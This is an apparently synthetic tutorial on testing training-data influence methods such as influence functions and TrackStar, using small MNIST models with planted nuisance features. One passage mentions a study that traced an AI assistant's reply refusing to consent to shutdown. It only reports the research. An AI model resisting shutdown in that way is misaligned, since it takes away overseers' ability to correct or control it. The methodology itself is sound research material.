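# Testing influence methods on small models with planted nuisance features before using them on large language models

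## What influence scores claim and why they need a test with a known answer

Training data attribution estimates which training examples contributed to a given behaviour of a model. For example, if a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) gives the wrong capital for a country, a developer may want to find the training documents that contributed to the mistake. Most methods assign an influence score to each pair of training example and query, where the query is a test input together with the model's output. The score estimates how strongly the example supports that output. These scores are hard to check on a large model. Researchers can check them on a small model, such as a network that reads handwritten digits, and the test is sharper if they first add a feature to the images that has nothing to do with the digit. A good method should not score two images as related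 just because they share that feature.

### From leaving an example out to the influence function

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$; for a language model, it is high when the model assigns low probability to the correct text. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. Training lowers the average loss over all $n$ training examples by moving the parameters against the gradient in small steps.

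In the plainest sense, a training example mattered if retraining the model without it would change the loss on the query. That change is the leave-one-out effect. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls an example a proponent if removing it raises the query loss and an opponent if removing it lowers the loss. Measuring the effect for all $n$ training examples takes $n$ further training runs.

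Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into modern machine learning. The derivation starts at a minimum of the training loss, where the pulls of all the training examples cancel. Now give one example $z_m$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. This upsets the balance by $\epsilon\nabla L(z_m)$. Moving the parameters by $\Delta\theta$ changes the total gradient by $H\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. The balance returns when

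$$\Delta\theta = -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m).$$

Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so in their notation a helpful example has a negative influence. With the sign flipped, so that higher means more support, the influence score is

$$s(z_m,z_q)=\nabla L(z_q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m).$$

Removing $z_m$ amounts to a weight change of $-1/n$, so it should raise the query loss by about $s/n$.

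The training gradient on the right measures how the example pulls on the parameters. It is small for examples the model already fits well and large for outliers. The query gradient on the left shows which parameter changes matter for the query. Between them is the inverse Hessian, which Koh and Liang explain as the "resistance" of the other training points. The parameters move little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small change there makes the model fit the rest of the data much worse. The same pull moves them much further in flat directions.

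An example with two parameters shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose the Hessian is diagonal, with entries 10 and 1, and the query's gradient is (2, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product with the query | Score with the inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 10 | 1 |
| B | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| C | (5, −4) | 6 | −3 |

The plain dot product ranks A first and B last. The inverse Hessian divides everything in the first direction by 10, which moves B to first place and changes C from helping the query to hurting it. With a thousand training examples, removing B should raise the query loss by about 0.004 and removing C should lower it by about 0.003. Using the cosine between gradients, which ignores their lengths, does not fix the plain ranking, because A still scores 0.89 and B only 0.45.

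Koh and Liang saw the same thing on real data. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian every training 7 appears to help a query 7 and every training 1 appears to hurt it. With the inverse Hessian, many of the harmful images were also 7s, so someone who expected images of the same digit to be helpful would have preferred the wrong scores, the ones computed without it.

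### Why neural networks break the derivation

The formula requires the parameters to be at a unique minimum, the Hessian to be invertible, and the change to the data to be small enough for a linear approximation. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets the first two conditions. A modern network has more parameters than its data can determine, so many settings fit equally well and the Hessian is flat in some directions. Developers also stop training early, to save money or avoid overfitting, and the curvature can be negative away from a minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the classical formula is undefined in this setting. On the third condition, *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) considers most of the broken assumptions repairable, but not the drift between the parameters with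 and without the change, which makes influence fade as training goes on.

In practice researchers replace $H$ with $G+\lambda I$. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature under the usual losses. The damping term $\lambda$ adds the same positive amount of curvature in every direction, so the sum always has an inverse. But damping can also change the ranking. If $G$ is the Hessian from the example above and $\lambda=10$, A scores 0.5 and B about 0.36, so A leads again. As $\lambda$ grows, the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product.

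The repair also changes what the formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that the damped formula approximates what happens when someone adjusts the trained model on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their original values. This is a different quantity from the leave-one-out effect, and the two often have different values in neural networks. The quantity a method is meant to estimate is called its estimand. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, measured how much the choice of estimand matters, using a logistic regression on images of clothing, where they could compute the Hessian accurately. The inverse-Hessian ranking was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking by the effect of one gradient step. Neither ranking was wrong, because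 they estimate different quantities, so disagreement between two methods doesn't by itself show that either has failed.

### The main families of methods

Large models require further approximations. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 billion billion entries, which is too many to store, let alone invert. The methods in use differ mainly in what they replace the Hessian with.

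- Gradient similarity leaves the Hessian out and takes the dot product or cosine of two gradients.
- K-FAC treats the layers of a network as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC then re-estimates how strong the curvature is along the resulting directions; Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used it on models of up to 52 billion parameters.
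- TRAK and TrackStar compress every gradient by random projection and use the way the compressed gradients vary together as a stand-in for curvature. TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, adds further rescaling.
- Other methods follow the training run. TracIn adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints, while Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) differentiates through every step of the run and so obtains the exact influence function for that run.

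MAGIC comes closest to a reference answer without retraining. However, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), it requires a separate computation for each query, and each one takes about as much compute as training the model.

### Why a convincing list is weak evidence

Chang and colleagues searched the 365 million passages used to train their 8-billion-parameter language model. Checking every passage by leaving it out and retraining would take 365 million more training runs, and they describe pretraining as "expensive to perform even once". It is therefore tempting to judge the method by whether the top-ranked passages look right.

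Their own results show how far that can mislead. They retrieved sentences for factual queries from a pool of 19.6 million, gave the finished model one more training step on each retrieved sentence, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. TrackStar's picks raised it by 0.90% on average. Sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52%, and the picks of BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by shared words and ignores the model, by 0.41%. Yet BM25 was much better at finding sentences that state the fact, so a human reader would probably have preferred its list. (One extra gradient step is close to what gradient methods estimate, which may flatter TrackStar somewhat. It still shows that stating a fact and moving the model are different properties.)

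An odd-looking list is no easier to interpret. Grosse and colleagues traced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they were about survival and loneliness. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models generalise more abstractly, and they may well be right. But the smaller model's list would look much the same if the score were merely picking up shared words, so we can't tell from the list which explanation is correct.

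### The saliency-map checks

Researchers studying image classifiers had run into this problem some years earlier. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered for a network's answer, and people tended to trust maps that highlighted the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which involves no trained network, produces images strikingly similar to some of these maps.

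Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The model randomisation test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map at each stage. The data randomisation test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that reflects what the network learned must change in both tests. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced the same maps however many layers were randomised. With Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over faded versions of the image, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers were randomised, even though the map's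 signed values no longer correlated with the original's, so visual inspection alone would have missed the change.

The reasoning behind the tests applies to any explanation method. Every method is invariant to some changes in the model or data, meaning its output stays the same. If a task requires the output to reflect one of those changes, the method is unsuitable for that task, and we can conclude this without knowing the correct output. A method that passes the tests, however, may still be wrong.

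Even a failed sanity check needs careful interpretation, because the result can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation passes when each picture contains several objects and only one of them determines the label. The experimenters knew which object mattered because they had set up the task that way, whereas nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph.

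### Nuisance features, and a different use of the word

A planted feature has the same advantage for testing influence scores, because the experimenter added it to the data and therefore knows whether it is relevant. The useful kind here is a nuisance feature, which should not matter for the behaviour being traced but can affect the score. It detects scores that change when they should stay the same, whereas the saliency tests detect methods whose output stays the same when it should change.

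Passage length is a naturally occurring nuisance feature. When Chang and colleagues ranked passages by the plain dot product, almost all the top results were long, because long passages tend to have large gradients. The blog post *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left* describes deliberately adding nuisance features to digits, with large values that are independent of the digit.

Logistic regression shows why an input's scale can distort influence scores. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. Making one input ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller leaves the predictions unchanged, but that input then contributes a hundred times as much to the dot product of two gradients. The curvature along that weight also grows a hundredfold, so an exact inverse Hessian cancels the change. Damping weakens the cancellation, and a cruder substitute for the Hessian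 may lose it altogether. An experiment can show whether a given method preserves it.

A planted feature is irrelevant to the label by design, but the network may still use it. A network can use random inputs to memorise individual images, and then two images that share those inputs may really influence each other.

Several papers use "nuisance" for something else, the randomness of training. Two runs on identical data start from different random parameters and see the examples in a different order, so they end in different models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the output for a query $q$ after training on a subset $S$ of the data as

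$$f_q(S,\xi)=F_q(S)+\varepsilon_q(S,\xi),$$

where $\xi$ stands for the random choices, $F_q(S)$ is the average over them and $\varepsilon_q$ is noise with mean zero. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, object to treating this noise as a nuisance at all. In their view the data determines a whole distribution of possible models, and an example can matter because removing it widens the spread of outputs, even if the average barely moves. Bae and colleagues use the word in yet another way, for the effect of simply training longer.

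Averaging over many training runs reduces noise but not the effect of a nuisance feature, because the feature is in the data of every run. An experiment has to deal with both. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) found that influence scores are very sensitive to the random starting point, the order of the data and the batch size. If a ranking changes after someone plants a feature and retrains once, the change may therefore be due only to the new run.

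## Building the small experiment: model, data and planted nuisance feature

Telling a real change from run-to-run noise takes many training runs, so one run should finish in seconds or minutes. The model should also be small enough that the experimenter can use exact gradients. If the gradients have to be compressed, a bad ranking could come from either the compression or the planted feature.

### The model and the data

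Logistic regression requires the least compute. With 784 pixels, a bias and ten digits, it has 7,850 parameters, so the full Hessian has about 62 million entries and fits in a laptop's memory. According to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026), influence functions accurately capture the effect of leave-one-out retraining for linear and logistic regression. If an inverse-Hessian score disagrees with retraining on this model, the most likely cause is a bug, which is much easier to find at this stage. But logistic regression has no hidden layers and a single minimum, so a method can work on it and still fail on a neural network.

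A small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of a few fully connected layers, violates the assumptions of the influence function in the same ways as a large network but takes little compute to train. The MLP in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) has two hidden layers of 16 units and 13,002 parameters. It trains for one pass over a tenth of MNIST, and the paper computes a leave-one-out ground truth for 200 randomly chosen training images. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) retrained a four-layer MLP on 5,000 random subsets of its training digits. It measured each method by its linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the effects predicted by summing influence scores and the outputs of the retrained models. Influence functions reached only 0.10, TRAK 0.11, TracIn 0.14 and the paper's own method 0.16. Those digits had no planted feature,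 so a low score on an MLP with a planted feature means little until one knows the score without it.

A small transformer uses the architecture behind language models, so it is closer to the eventual target, and it is the only one of the three in which passage length or a repeated prompt template can be the nuisance. However, it takes far more compute to train. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (word pieces), and its design calls for a second model trained without the property under study. It is also harder to guarantee that a planted feature is irrelevant in text, because almost any word helps to predict some other word, whereas a random number appended to a digit carries no information about the digit. This problem applies even to lexical distractors, which are passages worded like the query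 but without the answer, of the kind that *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) adds to its training data.

It makes sense to debug the code on logistic regression, run the main experiment on an MLP, and try only the methods that did well on both on a transformer.

The data should have classes that people agree on, so that ambiguous images can't explain a strange ranking. MNIST mostly does, and its labels also allow a quick proxy test of whether images of the same digit score higher than images of other digits. A few thousand training images are enough, and a smaller dataset will do for debugging. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (2024), for example, uses 200 points in two interlocking half-moons, 20 of them with flipped labels. Because the data are two-dimensional, the experimenter can plot every point next to its score.

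### The planted feature and the clean twin

The simplest nuisance is a set of $k$ random inputs appended to the 784 pixels of each image. These numbers are independent of the digit and of each other, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Each training image keeps its own numbers throughout training.

Extra inputs suit the nuisance feature better than pixel noise because they leave the digit intact and the network can in principle learn to ignore them. Pixel noise damages the digit as well as adding something irrelevant. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, added two levels of pixel noise to MNIST digits and fine-tuned a small convolutional network on one digit at a time. The noisy digits changed the network's outputs about as much as the clean ones did. They measured these changes directly, without a gradient-based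 score, so the finding is about learning. Pixel noise is therefore a poor test for scores, because a score that rates a noisy digit as highly as a clean one may be correct. Heavy pixel noise also changes what kind of classifier the network becomes. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) trained MLPs on MNIST at 21 noise levels and reported that, under heavy corruption, the network compares an image with the average of each class.

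The noisy network needs a clean twin, trained identically but without the nuisance. The clean twin should keep the $k$ extra inputs and receive zeros there. Both networks then have the same number of parameters and can start from the same random weights. They should also see the same images in the same batches and order. (Sindlinger and colleagues gave their pairs of models the same starting weights but ordered the data independently; in a small experiment there is no reason not to match the order too.)

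Both twins also have to be trained with the same optimiser. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the Shapley value of each training example, which is its average contribution to performance over many subsets of the data. With the same data and architecture, the values under plain stochastic gradient descent had a correlation of 0.06 with those under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If only one twin used Adam, the choice of optimiser could easily produce a larger difference than the nuisance feature.

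One pair of twins is not enough, because scores also change with the random seed. With, say, five pairs, we can compare the difference between a noisy network and its clean twin with the differences among the five clean networks. The difference within a pair is evidence about the nuisance only if it is clearly larger than the differences among the clean networks.

### Why the nuisance disturbs the score

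Take a single layer that multiplies an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the error at the layer's output, meaning how fast the loss rises as each output increases. The dot product of two such gradients therefore splits into two factors, as the TracIn paper, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), shows in an appendix:

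$$(\delta_m x_m^{\top})\cdot(\delta_q x_q^{\top})=(\delta_m\cdot\delta_q)\,(x_m\cdot x_q).$$

The score is the product of the output errors times the product of the inputs.

In logistic regression, the output error is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct digit. Suppose the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 for both images and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. The error product is then 0.011 if the images show the same digit and −0.0012 if they show different digits. Pixel values are never negative, so the input product can't be negative either. The sign therefore depends only on the error product, as it did for Koh and Liang's 1s and 7s without the inverse Hessian.

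Now append the nuisance inputs $u_m$ and $u_q$. The input product becomes

$$x_m\cdot x_q+\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{m,i}\,u_{q,i}.$$

Each term of the sum is a product of two independent numbers with mean zero and variance $s^2$, so it has mean zero and variance $s^4$. The $k$ variances add up to $ks^4$, so the sum has standard deviation $s^2\sqrt{k}$. The sum adds nothing on average, but it can shift the scores of individual pairs, and the ranking depends on those.

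Let the image product be 40, which is about right for two MNIST digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Treating the noise term as normally distributed gives these figures:

| Inputs $k$ | Standard deviation $s$ | Standard deviation of the noise term | Same-digit pairs with a flipped sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7 | practically none |
| 50 | 2 | 28 | 8% |
| 50 | 3 | 64 | 26% |
| 50 | 5 | 177 | 41% |
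| 800 | 1 | 28 | 8% |

With 50 inputs at $s=1$, the noise would have to fall more than five standard deviations below zero to flip a sign. At $s=5$, it flips the sign for 41% of same-digit pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. With the error products above, a same-digit image would then outscore an image of another digit only about 60% of the time. *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left* reports this kind of drop for its noisy MNIST network.

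Switching from the dot product to the cosine can't undo a flipped sign, because the cosine only divides the dot product by two positive vector lengths. It can still change the ranking, because it removes differences in vector length between images.

In an MLP, the dot product is the sum of these terms over the layers. Ding and colleagues use this identity to avoid storing each example's full gradient. The planted numbers enter the first layer's input product directly. They reach later layers only through the hidden units, so their effect there depends on how strongly the network still responds to them. Because the sum does not limit any layer's contribution, very large input products in the first layer can dominate the total.

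### Which correction each nuisance should need

Other nuisances disturb the same formula in other places, which gives a prediction about what should fix each of them.

| Nuisance | How to plant it in digits | Effect on the dot product | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise private to each example | Random extra inputs with large $s$ | Adds a random term to the input product | Per-parameter scaling |
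| Pattern shared by all examples | The same bright patch on every image | Adds the same constant to every input product | Whitening |
| Large gradients | Mislabelled or brightened images | Multiplies all of an example's scores | Normalisation |
| Feature correlated with the label | A patch on most of the 7s | Raises the input product of images with the patch | None |

**Private noise.** Per-parameter scaling divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size over many examples. For the weights on the planted inputs, that size is proportional to the noise strength $s$, so $s$ cancels and the standard deviation of the noise term falls to about $\sqrt{k}$, or 7 for 50 inputs. Scaling also changes the image part, but by an amount that hardly depends on $s$. Adam does a similar division during training, so for a network trained with Adam, the scaled gradient is also closer to the actual training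 step. In TrackStar, Chang and colleagues scale the gradients before compressing them by random projection. The projection mixes all parameters together, so scaling afterward can't reduce the noisy ones individually.

Dividing each gradient entry by its typical size does little when the noise is spread across the image pixels instead of confined to 50 extra inputs. The experiment can plant this kind of noise by drawing one random number per image, with a standard deviation of 13.3, and adding it along a fixed direction that spreads evenly over all 784 pixels. The noise term again has a standard deviation of 177, but the gradient now grows by a similar factor for every pixel, so the division leaves the balance between noise and image roughly unchanged. Whitening should correct for this noise because it accounts for how gradient entries vary together. An experiment that plants noise only in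 separate inputs therefore favours methods with per-parameter scaling, so it is worth running both versions.

If every image carries the same patch, every input product rises by the same amount. Suppose a query 4 has an input product of 80 with a training 4 that looks like it and 30 with one that doesn't. A patch that contributes 1,000 turns these into 1,080 and 1,030. The score still separates digits through the error product, but the less similar 4 now outranks the more similar one if its error is 5% larger. Whitening shrinks directions that many gradients share, which should restore the difference.

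Language models have this problem without anyone planting it. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rendered the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as True/False or a choice among four letters, and compared the gradients. Different benchmarks in similar formats had a cosine of about 0.4 after a correction for noise. The same benchmark in two dissimilar formats had a cosine near zero. (Kim and colleagues note that training on data in the right format often does improve benchmark results, so the shared format is not always a nuisance.)

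The published remedies differ in which patterns they treat as common. Chang and colleagues found that after whitening with statistics from the training data, the top-ranked passages still largely mimicked the queries' template. They then mixed in statistics from the queries' own gradients, where the template is common by design, with a weight of 0.90 or 0.99. *DeGMatch* (2026) subtracts the average gradient and removes the strongest shared directions when comparing examples, but still uses the full gradients when training on the selected ones. All of these could hurt on MNIST because, with only ten digits, the direction that marks an image as a 4 is common to a tenth of the data, and whitening may shrink it along with the patch.

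A training example with a large gradient tends to get large influence scores for every query. An image whose correct label gets a probability of 0.99 has an error of 0.01 at that label, while a misclassified image with a probability of 0.05 has an error of 0.95, so its scores are roughly a hundred times larger. In a text classification experiment, the TracIn paper found that misclassified examples were strong proponents or opponents of many different queries, and it filtered them out to see a clearer pattern. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) computes influence as the covariance between two examples' losses, which a few high-variance examples can also dominate, so it converts covariances into correlations. The equivalent for gradients is to scale each one to length 1.

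Whether gradient size is a nuisance depends on the question being asked. A mislabelled image may do more damage than a correctly labelled one, and leaving it out of training would show this. Normalisation is meant to hide this difference so that we can find examples that matter specifically for one query.

If 90% of the 7s carry a patch and other digits don't, a network will probably use the patch to recognise 7s. An influence score that links two images because both have the patch is then correct, and a correction that removed the link would make the score worse. A planted feature correlated with the label therefore belongs in the experiment only as a positive control, to check that a correction does not also erase real influence.

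Noise private to each example can push a network towards relying on a shortcut. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, built inputs from a core feature that determines the label, a stronger misleading feature that agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples, and Gaussian noise private to each example. Without the noise, the model relied on the misleading feature at first, but then had to learn the core feature to get the remaining 10% right. With the noise, it used the noise to memorise those exceptions, reached zero training loss and never switched to the core feature. So adding noise inputs to data that already contain a shortcut may change which features the network uses, and the clean twin would then differ from the noisy network in more than its gradients.

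### Checks before scoring

Three checks are cheap and should come before anyone computes an influence score.

- Both networks have learned the task. Their accuracy on held-out digits should be similar and high. If the noisy network is clearly worse, it makes larger errors, these enter the score as a factor, and a changed ranking may only reflect a worse classifier. Sindlinger and colleagues apply the mirror image of this check to a property that should matter: the model trained with it must prefer the correct sentence to every incorrect alternative, and the model trained without it must not. With a nuisance, both networks should pass.
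- The nuisance shows in the gradients. For one layer, the planted inputs' expected share of the squared gradient is $ks^2/(ks^2+\lVert x\rVert^2)$. If an image's product with itself is 100, that is a third for 50 inputs at $s=1$ and 93% at $s=5$. A much lower share usually points to preprocessing. For example, code that standardises every input turns $s=5$ into $s=1$, and every method then passes the test with ease.
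- Altering the nuisance leaves predictions unchanged. The experimenter draws new random numbers for the held-out images, or swaps them between images, and counts how many predictions change. It is worth looking at the loss as well as the predicted digit, because the score uses gradients of the loss.

The clean twin should get the second check too, because gradient entries can be somewhat imbalanced in scale even before anyone adds noise. *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left* sorts the gradient entries of its clean network by size and shows that the small ones contribute almost nothing to the plain score.

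### Irrelevant to the label, but not without influence

A network can pass all three checks and still have memorised difficult training images by their planted numbers, which identify each image perfectly.

Bombari and Mondelli (2023) demonstrated this in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* by adding a frame of random noise around MNIST digits and small colour photographs. After training, they blacked out the picture in each training image and showed the network only the noise frame. The frame was independent of the label, so a network that had ignored it could only guess, but the networks recovered the training labels more often than chance. Recovery was less frequent with larger training sets and, in their synthetic data, more frequent when noise made up a larger part of the input.

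Their mathematics bears directly on leave-one-out effects. Let $f$ be a model trained on all the data and $f_{-1}$ the same model trained without the image $z_1$. For regression models that fit their training data exactly, they prove that for any query $z$

$$f(z)-f_{-1}(z)=\mathcal{F}(z,z_1)\,\bigl[f(z_1)-f_{-1}(z_1)\bigr].$$

The left side is the leave-one-out effect on the query's output. The bracket is the effect on the removed image itself, and $\mathcal{F}$ measures the similarity of the two inputs under the model, given the rest of the data. If the query shares only the noise with $z_1$, $\mathcal{F}$ settles near a positive constant in the two types of model analysed. Removing the image therefore changes the output for such a query, so a score that links the image to the query is correct even though the noise is independent of every label.

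In the experiment with extra inputs, a new query has random numbers that no training image shares, so the effect is weaker and has no consistent direction, but it doesn't vanish. In a linear regression with many more examples than inputs, the exact inverse Hessian divides the noise term by $s^2$ and leaves a remainder with standard deviation $\sqrt{k}$. That remainder is part of the true leave-one-out effect, because each training image slightly shifts the weights on the planted inputs. Even a perfect method would therefore not exactly reproduce the clean twin's ranking. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) notes more generally that known provenance "is not itself causal ground truth", because a record of where data came from does not show how the model would have behaved without it.

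The experimenter can measure memorisation by repeating the third check on the training images. If new random numbers raise the loss much more on training images than on held-out images, the network has used the noise to memorise training images. Bombari and Mondelli's more direct test gives the network a blank image with a training image's noise. With ten digits, accuracy clearly above 10% is a sign of memorisation.

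More training images and correct labels both reduce the problem. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports synthetic experiments with 100 training examples in which learning of the real signal dominated as long as all labels were correct, and contrasts this with a run in which each label was flipped with a probability of 10%. Mislabelled digits are useful for testing normalisation, but combining them with private noise in the same run is therefore a bad idea. Drawing new random numbers each time an image is used in training would prevent memorisation altogether, but then a training example would no longer have a single gradient to score.

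### Varying the strength and the dimension

Testing a single noise level can mislead, because every method looks robust at $k=50$ and $s=1$, and the network may no longer learn the task at very large $s$. Increasing $s$ from zero (the clean twin) until accuracy starts to fall is better because it shows where each method breaks down. By the derivation, the plain dot product should start to break down roughly when $s^2\sqrt{k}$ approaches the typical image product. For 50 inputs and a typical product of 40, that means an $s$ of about 2.4.

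The number of inputs, $k$, needs its own sweep. Doubling $s$ has the same effect on the noise term as multiplying $k$ by 16, so 50 inputs at $s=2$ and 800 inputs at $s=1$ have the same flip rate in the table above. But per-parameter scaling cuts the noise term from 28 to 7 in the first setting and leaves it at 28 in the second. The second setting also adds four times as much total noise to each image ($ks^2$ is 800 instead of 200), which gives the network more noise to use for memorising. If only $s$ varies, a method may perform very well solely because of its scaling step.

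Having many inputs can also make the influence estimate differ greatly from the reference answer. In linear regression, the true leave-one-out change equals the influence estimate divided by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, a measure of how unusual its inputs are. The average leverage is the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. With 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, it is 0.1, and the estimate is typically about 10% too small. Adding 800 noise inputs raises it to 0.9, and the true change is typically around ten times the estimate. Since leverage varies between examples, the ranking of examples can change too. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), which deals with this high-dimensional case, retrains a logistic regression without the chosen examples to obtain the true effect. In a sweep over $k$, the number of training images should stay well above the number of inputs,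 or the influence function will fail for a reason unrelated to irrelevance.

Published tests that vary a noise level often put the noise somewhere else. Yang and colleagues generated 100 training examples with 10 random features each, and a target equal to a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, which meets the assumptions of the influence function, and varied the noise in the training targets and in the query targets separately. Their own method adds up influence along a path from a baseline dataset, whose targets carry little information about the query, to the real one. The LDS values are averages over 100 trials:

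| Noise in training targets | Noise in query targets | TracIn | Influence function | Integrated Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.634 | 0.744 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.423 | 0.768 |

Influence functions lose half their score between the first row and the last, even though every input is relevant in all three settings. The noise enters through the output errors, the other factor in the derivation. A plausible explanation is that the influence function is a linear approximation to a squared loss. With 100 examples and 10 features, the fitted model's predictions are typically off by about 0.32 times the noise in the training targets. In the first row that is 0.03, much smaller than the query's own noise of 1, so retraining barely changes the query's error and a linear approximation describes the change in loss well. In the last row it is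 0.32 and the query's noise is only 0.1, so retraining can easily change the sign of the query's error, which a linear approximation can't capture. The planted inputs can cause the same problem if they make the noisy network's predictions less stable, so when a method's LDS falls as $s$ rises, it is worth checking whether the queries' losses also vary more between retrained models.

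## A worked test: TrackStar scores on MNIST with and without nuisance features

Fabian Fuchs ran a small version of this experiment in 2026 for the blog post *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left*. He trained one small MLP on ordinary MNIST digits and another on digits with strong nuisance features, then scored training images against test images while adding the steps of TrackStar one at a time. On the digits with nuisance features, nearly all of the improvement came from dividing each gradient entry by its typical size, which raised the share of correct comparisons from 73% to 95%. Fuchs tried the later steps only on clean digits, so his results show what harm those steps can do but not whether they remove a nuisance.

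### The steps of a TrackStar score

TrackStar turns every example $z$ into a vector $G(z)$ and scores a pair by the cosine between the two vectors:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt V},\qquad s(z_m,z_q)=\frac{G(z_m)}{\lVert G(z_m)\rVert}\cdot\frac{G(z_q)}{\lVert G(z_q)\rVert}.$$

The operations apply from right to left, starting with the loss gradient. Chang and colleagues add up the gradients of all the tokens in a training passage, but only those of the answer tokens in a query. An MNIST image has a single label, so this step isn't needed.

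The second step divides the gradient by $\sqrt V$, where $V$ holds an estimate of each parameter's average squared gradient (its second moment). Optimisers such as Adam and Adafactor already track this during training. Both vectors in the dot product are divided by $\sqrt V$, so each parameter's contribution is divided by $V$. This amounts to replacing the Hessian with the diagonal of the Gauss–Newton matrix.

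*Ember* (2026), a paper about a memory-saving optimiser, notes that the second moment of a linear layer's gradient $\delta_i x_j$ splits into two factors if the squared errors and squared inputs are independent:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta_i x_j)^2]=\mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[x_j^2].$$

In a short training run of GPT-2-small, an estimate of this form had a correlation of 0.94 with Adam's second moment over 38 million embedding parameters. This is why the division cancels the scale of an input.

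The third step, $P$, is a random projection, which shortens the gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. Dot products stay the same on average but have some random error. Chang and colleagues compress the gradients of their 8-billion-parameter model to 65,536 numbers per passage, and the index for 365 million passages still takes up 87 terabytes. A full projection matrix would be too large to build, so they use a two-sided projection. For a gradient matrix $W$, it computes $P_0WP_1^{\top}$ with two small random matrices, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers for each of 16 groups of parameters. The division has to come before the projection, because the projection mixes the gradient entries.

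The fourth step is whitening. $R$ is the autocorrelation matrix of the projected gradients, which is the sum of each gradient's outer product with itself over many examples. Multiplying both vectors by $R^{-1/2}$ puts $R^{-1}$ between them in the dot product, where the influence function has the inverse Hessian. Unlike the second step, whitening also accounts for correlations between entries. Suppose two gradient entries both have a typical size of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 across examples. The query's gradient is (1, 0.5), training example A's is (1, 1), which fits the correlation, and training example B's is (0.6, −0.2). The plain cosine with the query is 0.95 for A and 0.71 for B. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ doesn't change these cosines, because both entries have the same typical size. After whitening, the cosine is 0.57 for A and 0.88 for B.

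The fifth step replaces $R$ with a mixture:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{query}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}.$$

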